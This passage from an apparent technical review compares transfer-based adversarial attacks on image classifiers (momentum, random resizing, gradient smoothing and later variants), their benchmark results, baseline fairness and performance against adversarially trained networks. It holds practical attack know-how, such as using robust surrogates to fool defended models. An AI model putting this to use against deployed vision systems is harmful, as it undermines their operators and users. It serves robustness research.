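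The experiments included interaction measurements for plain PGD and two other attacks, but not for momentum. One of the two averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise, and the other is Wu and colleagues' shortcut-connection attack. On ResNet-152, the average interaction was 0.926 for PGD, 0.270 with noise averaging and 0.037 with the shortcut method. Both methods also had lower interactions than PGD on the other three surrogates.

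FGSM's results are hard to explain with this theory. According to the same proofs, a single step has weaker interactions than a multi-step attack. In the simplified model, momentum falls between the two, because each gradient it averages is at least as large as the first one in the curved directions. If weak interactions were enough for transfer, FGSM would beat MI-FGSM, but it did worse on every pairing in the 2017 tests. An example also has to raise the loss enough to cause a misclassification, and FGSM often fails to do that even on its own surrogate.

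#### Penalising interactions directly

Experiments also support the theory. Zhang and colleagues used different settings to make perturbations for 50 photographs, always stopping at the same L2 norm, and transferred them between ResNets and DenseNets. For every pair of networks, the perturbations with weaker interactions transferred better. Because the norm was fixed, this is further evidence that size doesn't fully explain how well a perturbation transfers.

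They also changed the attack to maximise the loss minus a penalty for the average interaction. The table shows success rates on the three defended networks, in percent, averaged over three runs with ε = 16 and 100 steps of size 2. TI here is an iterative attack with a smoothed gradient.

| Surrogate | Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | PGD | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
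| ResNet-34 | PGD with penalty | 26.5 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| ResNet-34 | TI | 21.4 | 20.9 | 14.9 |
| ResNet-34 | TI with penalty | 33.6 | 33.2 | 24.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | PGD | 12.8 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | PGD with penalty | 28.0 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | TI | 26.8 | 26.1 | 19.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | TI with penalty | 38.0 | 42.2 | 29.0 |

The penalty alone helped about as much as smoothing the gradient. The penalty added 9 to 17 points to PGD and 9 to 16 points to TI. If smoothing worked mainly by weakening interactions, the penalty should have added less to TI, which already smooths the gradient, so the two probably work in largely different ways.

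The gain over PGD looks large partly because 100 steps is a bad setting for a plain iterative attack. Zhang and colleagues compensated for this in most of their other tests by scoring each attack at its best step, but they didn't do so for these defended networks.

The penalty may also do more than limit overfitting. When the attack used only the penalty, without the classification loss, its examples still transferred moderately well, and better than random noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that removing interactions damages the patterns a network uses to recognise an image. If so, the penalty is a second way of attacking the surrogate, and some of its gain is unrelated to how examples from ordinary attacks transfer.

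### Comparing the explanations under stricter conditions

Djilani and colleagues object that researchers tested most theories of transfer with large perturbations and weak targets. Of the ten theories they list, five were tested without any defended target, three with only targets that had single-step adversarial training, and two with targets that had multi-step adversarial training. The evidence for gradient similarity came from MNIST digits and simple networks without convolutions. The interaction theory was tested on ImageNet, but with ε = 16 and the three defended Inception networks. Djilani and colleagues recommend ε = 4 and much stronger defences, under which most transfer attacks that do well on normal networks rarely succeed.

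The objection limits how far the theories generalise, but it doesn't refute them. Djilani and colleagues compared attacks without measuring curvature, frequency content or interactions, and they say they don't intend to challenge all the earlier work. A theory could correctly explain why momentum helps against Inception v4 at ε = 16 even if momentum fails against a stronger defence. The low-frequency explanation predicts such failures, since it depends on a weakness that better training might remove.

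Their list also shows how loosely researchers connect attacks with theories. It links momentum to gradient similarity, random resizing to overlapping regions of adversarial examples, and gradient smoothing to interactions. However, the twelve methods that Zhang and colleagues analysed include momentum but not random resizing or gradient smoothing.

The evidence is strongest for gradient smoothing, because the frequency experiments varied the supposed cause directly and included controls of equal size. For momentum, the curvature argument and the overshooting argument of Tao and colleagues may describe the same fault, since a gradient that changes quickly also makes fixed steps overshoot. Both explain the gain over I-FGSM better than the gain over FGSM. Random resizing has the least specific support. Its gains are consistent with the analogy to data augmentation, and averaging over copies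 should smooth the loss, but none of these studies measured whether resizing makes the surrogate's gradient steadier, or whether that is why its examples transfer. A test of this would have to compare attacks with and without resizing at the same L2 norm, because extra steps and fewer reversals also make the perturbation larger.

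## Did later attacks improve on these three under fair comparison?

In 2019 the combination of momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing (TI-DIM) fooled eight defences on 82% of images on average. Later that year, *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) reported a 93.5% success rate on the three defended networks, and dozens of other attacks followed. Most change the point at which the attacker computes the gradient, or average several gradients before each step. Each extra gradient requires another backward pass, and the newer attacks often used many more gradients than the older attacks they beat.

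### Looking ahead before each step

MI-FGSM computes each gradient at the current image. But the attacker already has a running sum of past gradients and will probably keep moving in its direction, so they can compute the gradient a little further along instead. Yurii Nesterov introduced this change to ordinary momentum in 1983, and Lin and colleagues applied it to the attack as NI-FGSM:

x̃ₜ = x*ₜ + α · μ · gₜ

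gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

x*ₜ₊₁ = x*ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Each NI-FGSM step still takes one backward pass. Taken literally, though, its look-ahead formula hardly moves the image. Each gradient is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, which makes the average entry about 0.000004. Even at the tenth step, the look-ahead would shift the average pixel value by less than 0.0001 units, and NI-FGSM would give the same results as MI-FGSM. Since the published results differ, the code behind them probably divides by the average absolute value instead of the sum, which makes the entries 268,203 times larger. This scaling changes how far ahead NI-FGSM looks but doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of the accumulated gradient.

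Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the running sum is the best direction for looking ahead. Their pre-gradient version looks ahead along the previous step's gradient alone. Their main attack, EMI-FGSM, averages the gradients at 11 evenly spaced points along that direction, some ahead of the current image and some behind it, and adds the average to the running sum. The table gives their success rates, in percent, with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

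| Attack | Backward passes per step | Inc-v4 | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 44.5 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 6.5 |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 51.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Pre-gradient momentum | 1 | 60.2 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 72.7 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 10.9 |

Nesterov's look-ahead added 7 points against Inception v4 and nothing against the defended networks. EMI-FGSM improved on MI-FGSM against every target. With four normally trained surrogates, its success rates on the defended networks were 69.0%, 62.0% and 43.0%, compared with 39.7%, 35.5% and 23.8% for MI-FGSM. But EMI-FGSM used 11 times as many gradients, and the comparison doesn't show whether the sampling direction or the averaging caused the gain.

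### Averaging over altered copies

Lin and colleagues also proposed averaging the gradient at each step over five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They justified this by showing that the loss on four normally trained networks stays nearly the same when pixel values are multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy's factor, 1/16 or 0.0625, is below the smallest they tested.

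Adding the copies to NI-FGSM raised its success rates from Inception v3 to the defended networks from 12.9%, 12.8% and 6.4% to 31.6%, 30.0% and 17.4%. Adding both the copies and the look-ahead to TI-DIM gave these rates:

| Surrogates | Attack | Inc-v3ens3 | Inc-v3ens4 | IncRes-v2ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | TI-DIM | 38.6 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| Inception v3 | with scaled copies and look-ahead | 61.5 | 56.9 | 40.7 |
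| Four normally trained networks | TI-DIM | 85.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| Four normally trained networks | with scaled copies and look-ahead | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.3 |

Variance tuning, from 2021, uses random points near the image. The attacker computes

V(x) = (average gradient at random points near x) − (gradient at x)

and adds V to the gradient before updating the running sum. Wang and colleagues, in the formula they give in their 2026 benchmark, take V and the gradient at the same image. The gradient at x then cancels, and what remains is simply the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The original attack takes V from the previous step, so there the cancellation is only approximate. The usual setting is 20 random points per step, or about 200 backward passes for a ten-step attack.

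Other attacks alter the copies more heavily. Admix keeps the scaled copies and blends a small portion of a photograph from another class into each. Block shuffle and rotation cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, so that the surrogate receives the same parts of the object in different places. The structure invariant attack applies a different random transformation to each block. Zhou reports that the 2025 attack on rescaled and repositioned inputs transfers better than earlier input transformations and can be combined with them.

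### The same attack in different papers

These attacks were usually compared with MI-FGSM, so MI-FGSM's own performance matters. Four papers report success rates for it from 22.8% to 50.5% on Inc-v3ens3 with several surrogates.

| Paper | Surrogates | ε | Steps | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (2018) | four normally trained, two defended | 15 | 18 of size 1 | 5,000 that all seven networks label correctly | 22.8% |
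| Dong and colleagues (2017) | the same six | 16 | 20 of size 0.8 | 1,000 that all seven networks label correctly | 37.6% |
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | four normally trained | 16 | 10 of size 1.6 | 1,000 from the ImageNet validation set | 39.7% |
| Dong and colleagues (2019) | four normally trained | 16 | 10 of size 1.6 | 1,000 from the competition collection | 50.5% |

The range of nearly 28 points is larger than the average of 16 points that random resizing added to MI-FGSM in the 2019 tests with four surrogates. The last two rows are the most alike, but they differ in the photographs and in one surrogate, a ResNet with 101 layers in the 2021 paper and 152 in the 2019 one. The photographs probably explain about half of the 11-point gap, because FGSM from Inception v3 scored 10.2% on Inc-v3ens3 in the 2021 paper and 15.6% in the 2019 one.

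Reported success rates differ between studies even when the attack uses a single surrogate. Three studies ran ten steps of MI-FGSM at ε = 16 from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. Wang and colleagues (2026) got a success rate of 37.4%. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, got 51.9%, with steps of 2 instead of 1.6. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, got 55.8%, even though they kept only photographs that their convolutional networks all labelled correctly, which should lower the rate. Public collections hold several differently trained versions of ResNet-50, so the three studies may not have used the same one.

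A baseline can also be weak because of its settings. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with a TI-DIM that used a 7 × 7 smoothing kernel instead of the 15 × 15 kernel that Dong and colleagues (2019) used against defences. From Inception v3 to IncRes-v2ens, this TI-DIM scored 22.5%, compared with 37.4% in the 2019 paper. Easier photographs in the 2019 paper explain some of the difference, but without smoothing the scores were only 3.3 points apart (9.7% for Lin and colleagues and 13.0% in the 2019 paper). Lin and colleagues' full attack with scaled copies scored 40.7%, barely above the original TI-DIM.

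Lin and colleagues also report inconsistent step sizes. Their algorithm sets the step size to ε/T, but their experiments list 16 steps of size 1.6 at ε = 16, where the formula gives 1.

### Giving every attack the same number of copies

Zhao and colleagues tested whether newer attacks beat older ones of the same type when both have the same budget. They sorted 23 attacks into five categories and ran each attack's core technique alone, so random resizing, for example, ran without momentum. They plotted each attack's success against the number of steps to avoid stopping some attacks too early or running others too long. Momentum attacks did best at about ten steps, while input transformations needed about 50.

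Among the input transformations tested, random resizing (DI) outperformed the later attacks, which were translation, scaled copies, variance tuning and Admix. Earlier comparisons had hidden this because the attacks used different numbers of copies. From Inception v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning scored 68.62% with 20 copies, while DI scored 65.38% with its usual single copy. When DI also used 20 copies, it scored 76.46%.

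The table shows the success rates from ResNet-50 at ε = 16, in percent. The five input transformations used five copies and 50 steps.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Momentum (MI) | 85.7 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 31.4 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| Translation (TI) | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
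| Scaled copies | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DI led on all four targets. Translation came second, but less clearly, because variance tuning beat it on Inception v3 and on the transformer. This ranking did not hold on Google's image-labelling service, where the five attacks scored between 61% and 67%, with Admix first. Zhao and colleagues tested only 100 images per attack there, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

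Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to its larger effect on the network's output, which they measure as the average change in the predicted label's logit. The change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for translation, 0.00039 for scaled copies, 0.000091 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. These values don't explain the size of the differences in transfer, because translation transferred nearly as well as DI to DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 with a value less than a hundredth of DI's.

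Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) searched for the best combination of techniques in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They used ε = 8, 100 steps and one altered copy per step. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate against the other nine, and measured the targets' accuracy on 5,000 images that all ten had labelled correctly before the attack. Average accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM and 42.42% under the best combination, which used random resizing, translation, pre-gradient momentum, random noise and a step that drops random patches of the perturbation.

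Replacing the pre-gradient momentum with Nesterov's version gave 42.45%, against 42.46% with plain momentum, so the look-ahead that had helped so much from Inception v3 to Inception v4 made almost no difference here. Adding scaled copies to the best combination weakened it, at 43.12%, and adding Admix weakened it further, at 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that so many alterations together leave too little of the original image intact. They kept each technique's default settings, so a tuned version might do better.

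They also compared variance tuning with a baseline that adds the same random noise, runs the same number of backward passes and averages the gradients, and the baseline was the stronger attack. The interaction penalty that Wang, Ren and colleagues proposed in 2020 similarly lost to a baseline that drops random patches of the perturbation and averages the gradients. This weakens the experimental case for the interaction theory, because some of the penalty's gain may come from averaging gradients over randomly altered inputs, which helps whether or not the interactions matter.

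A weak baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of other types of attack. When Li and colleagues added NAA, which targets the surrogate's internal features, to I-FGSM, the average accuracy of the targets fell from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they added it to the best combination, the accuracy was 42.60%, slightly worse for the attacker than without it.

Li and colleagues implemented translation invariance (TI) by shifting the image instead of smoothing the gradient, which they found more effective. Their TI is therefore a different attack from the one that fooled the defended networks in 2019.

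### How visible the perturbations are

All of these comparisons hold ε fixed, which doesn't make the perturbations equally visible. Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on five measures of visibility. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average change grows and converts into a root-mean-square change per pixel value:

RMS = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

SSIM compares local structure and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and is 0 for identical ones. The RMS figures below are approximate conversions from the published averages, and the last column repeats each attack's success rate on DenseNet-121.

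| Attack | PSNR | RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6% |
| Momentum (MI) | 24.9 | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 85.7% |
| Random resizing (DI) | 28.0 | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0% |
| Translation (TI) | 27.9 | 10.3 | 0.712 | 0.178 | 96.9% |
| Variance tuning | 27.3 | 11.0 | 0.693 | 0.200 | 95.4% |
| CDA, a trained generator network | 24.2 | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 99.2% |

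Momentum makes the perturbation much larger, as expected from its steadier updates. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer may come at the expense of stealth, since almost all 23 attacks were more visible than PGD. The generator networks, for example, were among the most transferable attacks and also the most visible.

DI hardly fits this pattern. Its perturbations are almost the same size as PGD's and score almost the same on SSIM and LPIPS, but its success rate was 19 points higher on DenseNet-121 and 26 points higher on Inception v3. This is close to the equal-size comparison needed to support random resizing, and it shows that larger perturbations don't account for DI's gain. Of the five measures, only FID, which compares the statistics of whole sets of images, clearly separated DI from PGD. It was about twice as high for DI (66.1 against 33.8).

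Ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of adversarial images, made from ten photographs with the 23 attacks and PGD. They too rated the generator networks' images the worst. The perturbations are distinctive enough that a small network, ResNet-18, correctly identified the attack behind an image 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing among the 24.

### The 2026 benchmark

The largest comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They ran the untargeted attacks, except those that train a generator, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate at ε = 16, in ten steps of 1.6, on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition's collection. Input transformations run on top of MI-FGSM, so "DI" in the table is the attack earlier sections call DIM. HGD is the denoiser that won the 2017 defence track. All figures are success rates in percent.

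| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin (transformer) | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 17.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 18.2 |
| Variance tuning | 70.8 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| EMI-FGSM | 84.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 42.5 |
| TI | 57.9 | 38.9 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Scaled copies | 70.2 | 52.1 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| DI | 71.0 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
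| Admix | 79.9 | 67.7 | 58.2 | 50.7 |
| DI with several resizing factors (DEM) | 93.1 | 91.0 | 71.4 | 74.8 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 96.8 | 90.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

Some of the table's results contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. Admix beats DI on every target in the table, by 9 to 13 points, but was the weakest of the five input transformations in their tests. However, the benchmark uses each attack's own settings and doesn't equalise the number of copies, and Admix normally averages over several copies while DI uses one. The supplement to *Learning to Transform* (2024) also lists unequal budgets, with 16 copies for an attack that masks blocks of the image and 20 for one that alters its frequencies.

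The DEM row fits Zhao and colleagues' findings better. DEM averages the gradient over several copies of the image, resized by different factors and padded, so it is close to DI with more computation. It beats Admix by 13 to 24 points, and Wang and colleagues note that some attacks that use many copies don't outperform it.

TI does much worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, while Zhao and colleagues treat TI as a random translation of each copy. Adding smoothing to MI-FGSM left its success rate unchanged on VGG-16 and lowered it by 9 points on Swin, but raised it by 7.5 points on HGD and 19 on DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. This agrees with the 2019 finding that smoothing helps mainly against defences. On HGD, however, smoothing helped MI-FGSM more than random resizing did in 2019, while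 resizing is ahead in the 2026 benchmark, by 42.0% to 25.4%.

Some newer momentum attacks did little or no better than MI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM replaces the sign step with step sizes that adapt to each pixel value, which should help if I-FGSM fails because it overshoots, as Tao and colleagues argue. Averaged over all 13 networks and defences in the benchmark, it scored 39.9%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM and 52.7% for the older variance tuning. AI-FGTM, which adapts its steps with the Adam optimiser, scored 36.3%. The best of the momentum-type attacks, MEF, searches for a region where even the lowest loss is high. It reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 77.5% on average.

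The block-based attacks have the best claim to a real improvement over random resizing. Among the three convolutional targets other than the surrogate, block shuffle and rotation ties DEM on Inception v3 and beats it by up to 6 points on the other two. It beats DEM by 6 to 16 points on the four transformer-type networks. Zhao and colleagues found that DI beats its successors, but the block-based attacks came after the ones they tested. OPS, which applies random transformations and random perturbations together, leads the table on every target. No published comparison here tests OPS or block shuffle and rotation against DI at an equal number of copies, and such a comparison might shrink their leads.

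### When random resizing hurts

All these rankings are for a normally trained surrogate. Jiang and Chen changed only the surrogate. Their attack was MI-FGSM at ε = 16 with a version of random resizing that shrinks the image to as little as 90% of its side length and pads it back to full size. They tested the examples on Inception v3 and three newer networks.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with resizing | Change |
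|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 44.0% | 58.6% | +14.6 |
| ResNet-50, multi-step adversarial training | 76.0% | 65.7% | −10.3 |

With the adversarially trained surrogate, resizing lowered the success rate on all four targets, by 5 points on Inception v3 and 16 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt. Even with resizing, that surrogate was the better of the two.

Jiang and Chen measured how resizing changes the surrogate's gradient, which earlier explanations of random resizing had not tested. Resizing distorted the gradient by a similar amount on normally and adversarially trained surrogates. Normally trained surrogates have noisy gradients, and averaging over random sizes also removed some of that noise. Adversarially trained networks have little noise to remove, so resizing distorts their gradients with almost no benefit to the attacker. Jiang and Chen present this as a possible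 mechanism, not an established one. In a test that separated the two parts of the transformation, changing the image's size had about four times the effect of changing its position.

The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was within 1.5 points of zero. On ImageNet, it matters when testing a defence with an adversarially trained surrogate, because many attack programs turn on random resizing by default, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

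## Do these attacks work on networks trained with multi-step adversarial training?

These attacks are much less effective against networks trained on adversarial examples made with several gradient steps. Momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, used together on one normally trained surrogate, fool a 2020 network of this kind on about 3% of photographs at ε = 4 and 18% at ε = 16. Tramèr and colleagues trained the three defended networks on examples made with a single gradient step, and by 2019 an attacker with four normally trained surrogates could fool them on about 80% of photographs.

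### How multi-step training works

Multi-step training has the same aim as single-step training, but it searches harder for the worst point within ε of each photograph. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, lay out the standard multi-step procedure. For each photograph x, the training program starts from a change δ that is either zero or random, and repeats this update N times:

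δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇J_θ(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

It then updates the weights θ on the image x + δ with the correct label. This amounts to running the PGD attack on the current weights before every weight update.

On the invented one-pixel loss from earlier, 1 + 0.05t − 0.15·sin(t), FGSM jumped to t = −16, where the loss is only 0.16. A multi-step attack that starts at t = 3 and takes ten steps of one unit climbs to t = 6, where the slope is negative, then alternates between 5 and 6 and ends at t = 5 with a loss of 1.39. The maximum is 1.84, so attackers often restart from several random points. Even so, training against the multi-step attack can no longer get a low loss just by tilting the slope at the original photograph.

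N-step adversarial training needs N extra backward passes for each image, so it takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Earlier researchers had needed 80 hours to do it on CIFAR-10.

The three defended networks were trained on one-step adversarial examples, most of them generated from frozen networks. Such examples don't adapt as the network being trained develops new weak points.

Wong and colleagues found that single-step adversarial training can be enough if the step starts from a random point. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested each with a 50-step attack and ten random restarts. Under this attack, a network trained with plain FGSM had 0.00% accuracy, while one trained with a random start and a step size of 10 had 46.06%, close to the 50.69% of a network trained with seven steps. Tramèr and colleagues had tried random starts too, but with a more restricted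 starting point and step size.

Single-step adversarial training can also fail to make a network robust without a large drop in clean accuracy. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports ImageNet runs of single-step training with a random start, tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that have access to the weights. A ResNet-50 trained at ε = 2 classified 67.83% of clean images and 43.58% of attacked images correctly. At ε = 4, it still classified 66.75% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% of attacked ones. A smaller ResNet-18 trained the same way at ε = 4 classified 21.11% of attacked images correctly.

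### Direct attacks on the two kinds of network

Ensemble adversarial training gives almost no protection against an attacker who has the weights. When Xie and colleagues reran the winning 2017 attack with IncRes-v2ens, a network trained this way, among the surrogates, it mislabelled 95.4% of the images.

Multi-step adversarial training gives partial protection. Djilani and colleagues took their targets from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. At ε = 4, a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020 keeps 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the top entry, a large transformer called Swin-L, keeps 59.56%. Both figures count images that the network misclassifies without any attack as errors. They don't show that these networks would withstand attacks at ε = 16, the bound used against the defended Inception networks.

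An older comparison put both kinds of training side by side. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested eight ImageNet models, including an Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training and a ResNet-152 with added denoising layers, trained on multi-step examples. Their makers had intended both for ε = 16. Across all their tests, the researchers concluded that "the most robust defenses are still the adversarially trained models". They also warned that two defences can swap places when the bound or the number of attack steps changes, so one setting isn't enough to rank them. Robustness came with lower clean accuracy: 73.5% for the ensemble-trained network and 64.3% for the multi-step one, compared with 78.0% for a normal Inception v3. (Part of that difference may come from the architectures.)

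### The three attacks at ε = 4 and ε = 16

Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks, nine that rely on transfer alone and four that also query the target. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ε = 4, with a normally trained Wide ResNet-50-2 as the surrogate for most of the transfer attacks. They count an attack as successful if it changes the target's prediction, so images that the target mislabels even without an attack inflate these rates much less than they do in the 2026 benchmark.

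According to the paper's list of settings, every one of these attacks except UAP (a single perturbation for all images) uses momentum. The attack labelled TI-FGSM also resizes the image at random, so it is actually TI-DIM, the combination that averaged 82% over eight defences in 2019 with four surrogates. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ε = 4 | Robust ResNet-50, ε = 4 | Robust Swin-L, ε = 4 | Undefended ResNet-50, ε = 16 | Robust ResNet-50, ε = 16 | Robust Swin-L, ε = 16 |
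|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| DIM | 71.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 94.6 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
| TI-DIM | 43.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 6.8 |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 66.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 94.8 | 13.7 | 5.1 |
| Admix | 77.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 98.3 | 14.5 | 5.1 |
| LGV | 90.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 99.7 | 15.5 | 4.8 |

LGV trains the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, saves many sets of weights along the way, and attacks a different set at each step. It is the best transfer attack on the undefended network but gains almost nothing on the robust ones. In the table, its success rate falls from 90.1% on an undefended ResNet-50 to 2.9% on a robust one. Djilani and colleagues highlight a similar fall, from 87.39% to 2.17%, but the robust network in that comparison is a ResNet-18.

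As in 2019, gradient smoothing makes DIM worse on the undefended network and better on the robust ones, but the effect is weaker. At ε = 16, smoothing multiplies DIM's success rate on the two robust networks by only about 1.4 and 1.5, compared with two to three on the three defended networks in the 2019 attacks from Inception v3. This fits the low-frequency explanation, under which better training might remove some of the weakness that smoothing exploits. However, the networks and surrogates also differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

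None of the newer attacks in the table beats TI-DIM on either robust network at ε = 16, even though Admix uses 150 gradients and TI-DIM uses 10. At ε = 4, the attacks on Swin-L differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, or about 15 images out of 5,000, so their ranking there means little.

Taking five times as many steps at ε = 16 strengthened the attacks only slightly. On the robust ResNet-50, MI-FGSM rose from 11.2% to 13.3% and TI-DIM from 18.0% to 20.3%.

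### The adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the adversarially trained target mislabels about 40% of the images under each of the classic attacks, but most of that is probably clean error, as noted earlier.

The researchers don't publish the clean error, but the column itself narrows it down. The lowest score that any untargeted attack gets on this network is 38.4%, from a generator-based attack called ADA. Unless ADA's changes accidentally correct many images, the clean error can't be much higher than that. A lower estimate comes from the ResNet-50 trained in a single step at ε = 2, which had a clean error of 32.2% on other photographs. The earlier conversion formula, s = (E − c)/(1 − c), then gives a range for how often each attack fools the network on images it would otherwise label correctly:

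| Attack | Published score | Success if clean error is 38.4% | Success if clean error is 32.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| FGSM | 40.0% | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| DIM | 41.4% | 4.9% | 13.6% |
| TI with momentum | 41.7% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.5% | 42.3% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The higher clean error looks more likely. Weak attacks of quite different kinds all score between 39% and 40%, as they would if nearly all their successes were images the network misclassifies even without an attack. Whatever the true clean error, the benchmark has only 1,000 images, so momentum adds nine images to I-FGSM's score, and the best of the three classic changes adds 20.

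The targeted results avoid the problem, because a network almost never gives a clean photograph the one wrong label the attacker picked. Of the 25 targeted attacks Wang and colleagues ran, 24 had success rates of at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. One of these, L2T, learns which input transformations to combine. Its success rate was 80.5% on VGG-16 and 86.8% on the HGD denoiser, but 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

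OPS is the exception, with 45.2%. Oddly, that is more than double its 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and the benchmark paper doesn't explain why. DRA, the strongest untargeted attack on this network, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images more closely. These two results show that transfer to an adversarially trained network can work at ε = 16. Djilani and colleagues tested neither attack, so their performance at ε = 4 is unknown.

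Wang and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues for this network, and Wong and colleagues' method is single-step training with a random start. The column therefore probably describes a faster alternative rather than multi-step training itself, attacked at a bound well above the ε = 2 of Wong and colleagues' main ImageNet result.

### Attacking from a robust surrogate

So far the surrogates have been normally trained, but an attacker can also download a robust network and compute the examples on it. Djilani and colleagues compared two versions of Wide ResNet-101-2 as surrogates, one normally trained and one robust, at ε = 4. The table gives success rates in percent, for the normal surrogate first and then the robust one.

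| Target | MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 51.6 → 16.0 | 66.0 → 15.3 | 41.5 → 8.5 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 1.5 → 13.8 | 2.0 → 12.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.9 → 9.7 | 1.2 → 7.3 |
| Mixture of a robust and a normal network | 2.0 → 7.6 | 2.8 → 7.1 | 2.1 → 5.1 |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5 → 8.9 | 0.9 → 8.7 | 1.2 → 6.8 |

Switching to a robust surrogate raised the success rate by about 6.5 points on average over all the attacks and robust targets, and on Swin-L it multiplied MI-FGSM's success rate by more than 17. On the undefended target it lowered the success rate by an average of 35 points, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained risks doing worse by switching.

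With the robust surrogate, the later two changes give little or no benefit. Random resizing changed MI-FGSM's success rate by between −0.7 and +1.4 points. Adding smoothing to DIM lowered its rate on all five targets, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the four defended ones. Jiang and Chen had found much the same for resizing at ε = 16. Their explanation, that a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, may also apply to smoothing. If so, the combination that worked best against the 2017 defences is the wrong choice for an attacker who already has a good surrogate.

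LGV gained almost nothing from the robust surrogate, with its success rate on Swin-L rising from 1.1% to 1.6%. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, and because this extra training is ordinary rather than adversarial, it removed the surrogate's robustness. All ten weight sets that the researchers checked had a robust accuracy of 0%.

To find out why robust surrogates work better on robust targets, Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of normal surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This supports the view that attacks transfer better between networks with similar gradients.

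### What a failed transfer attack shows

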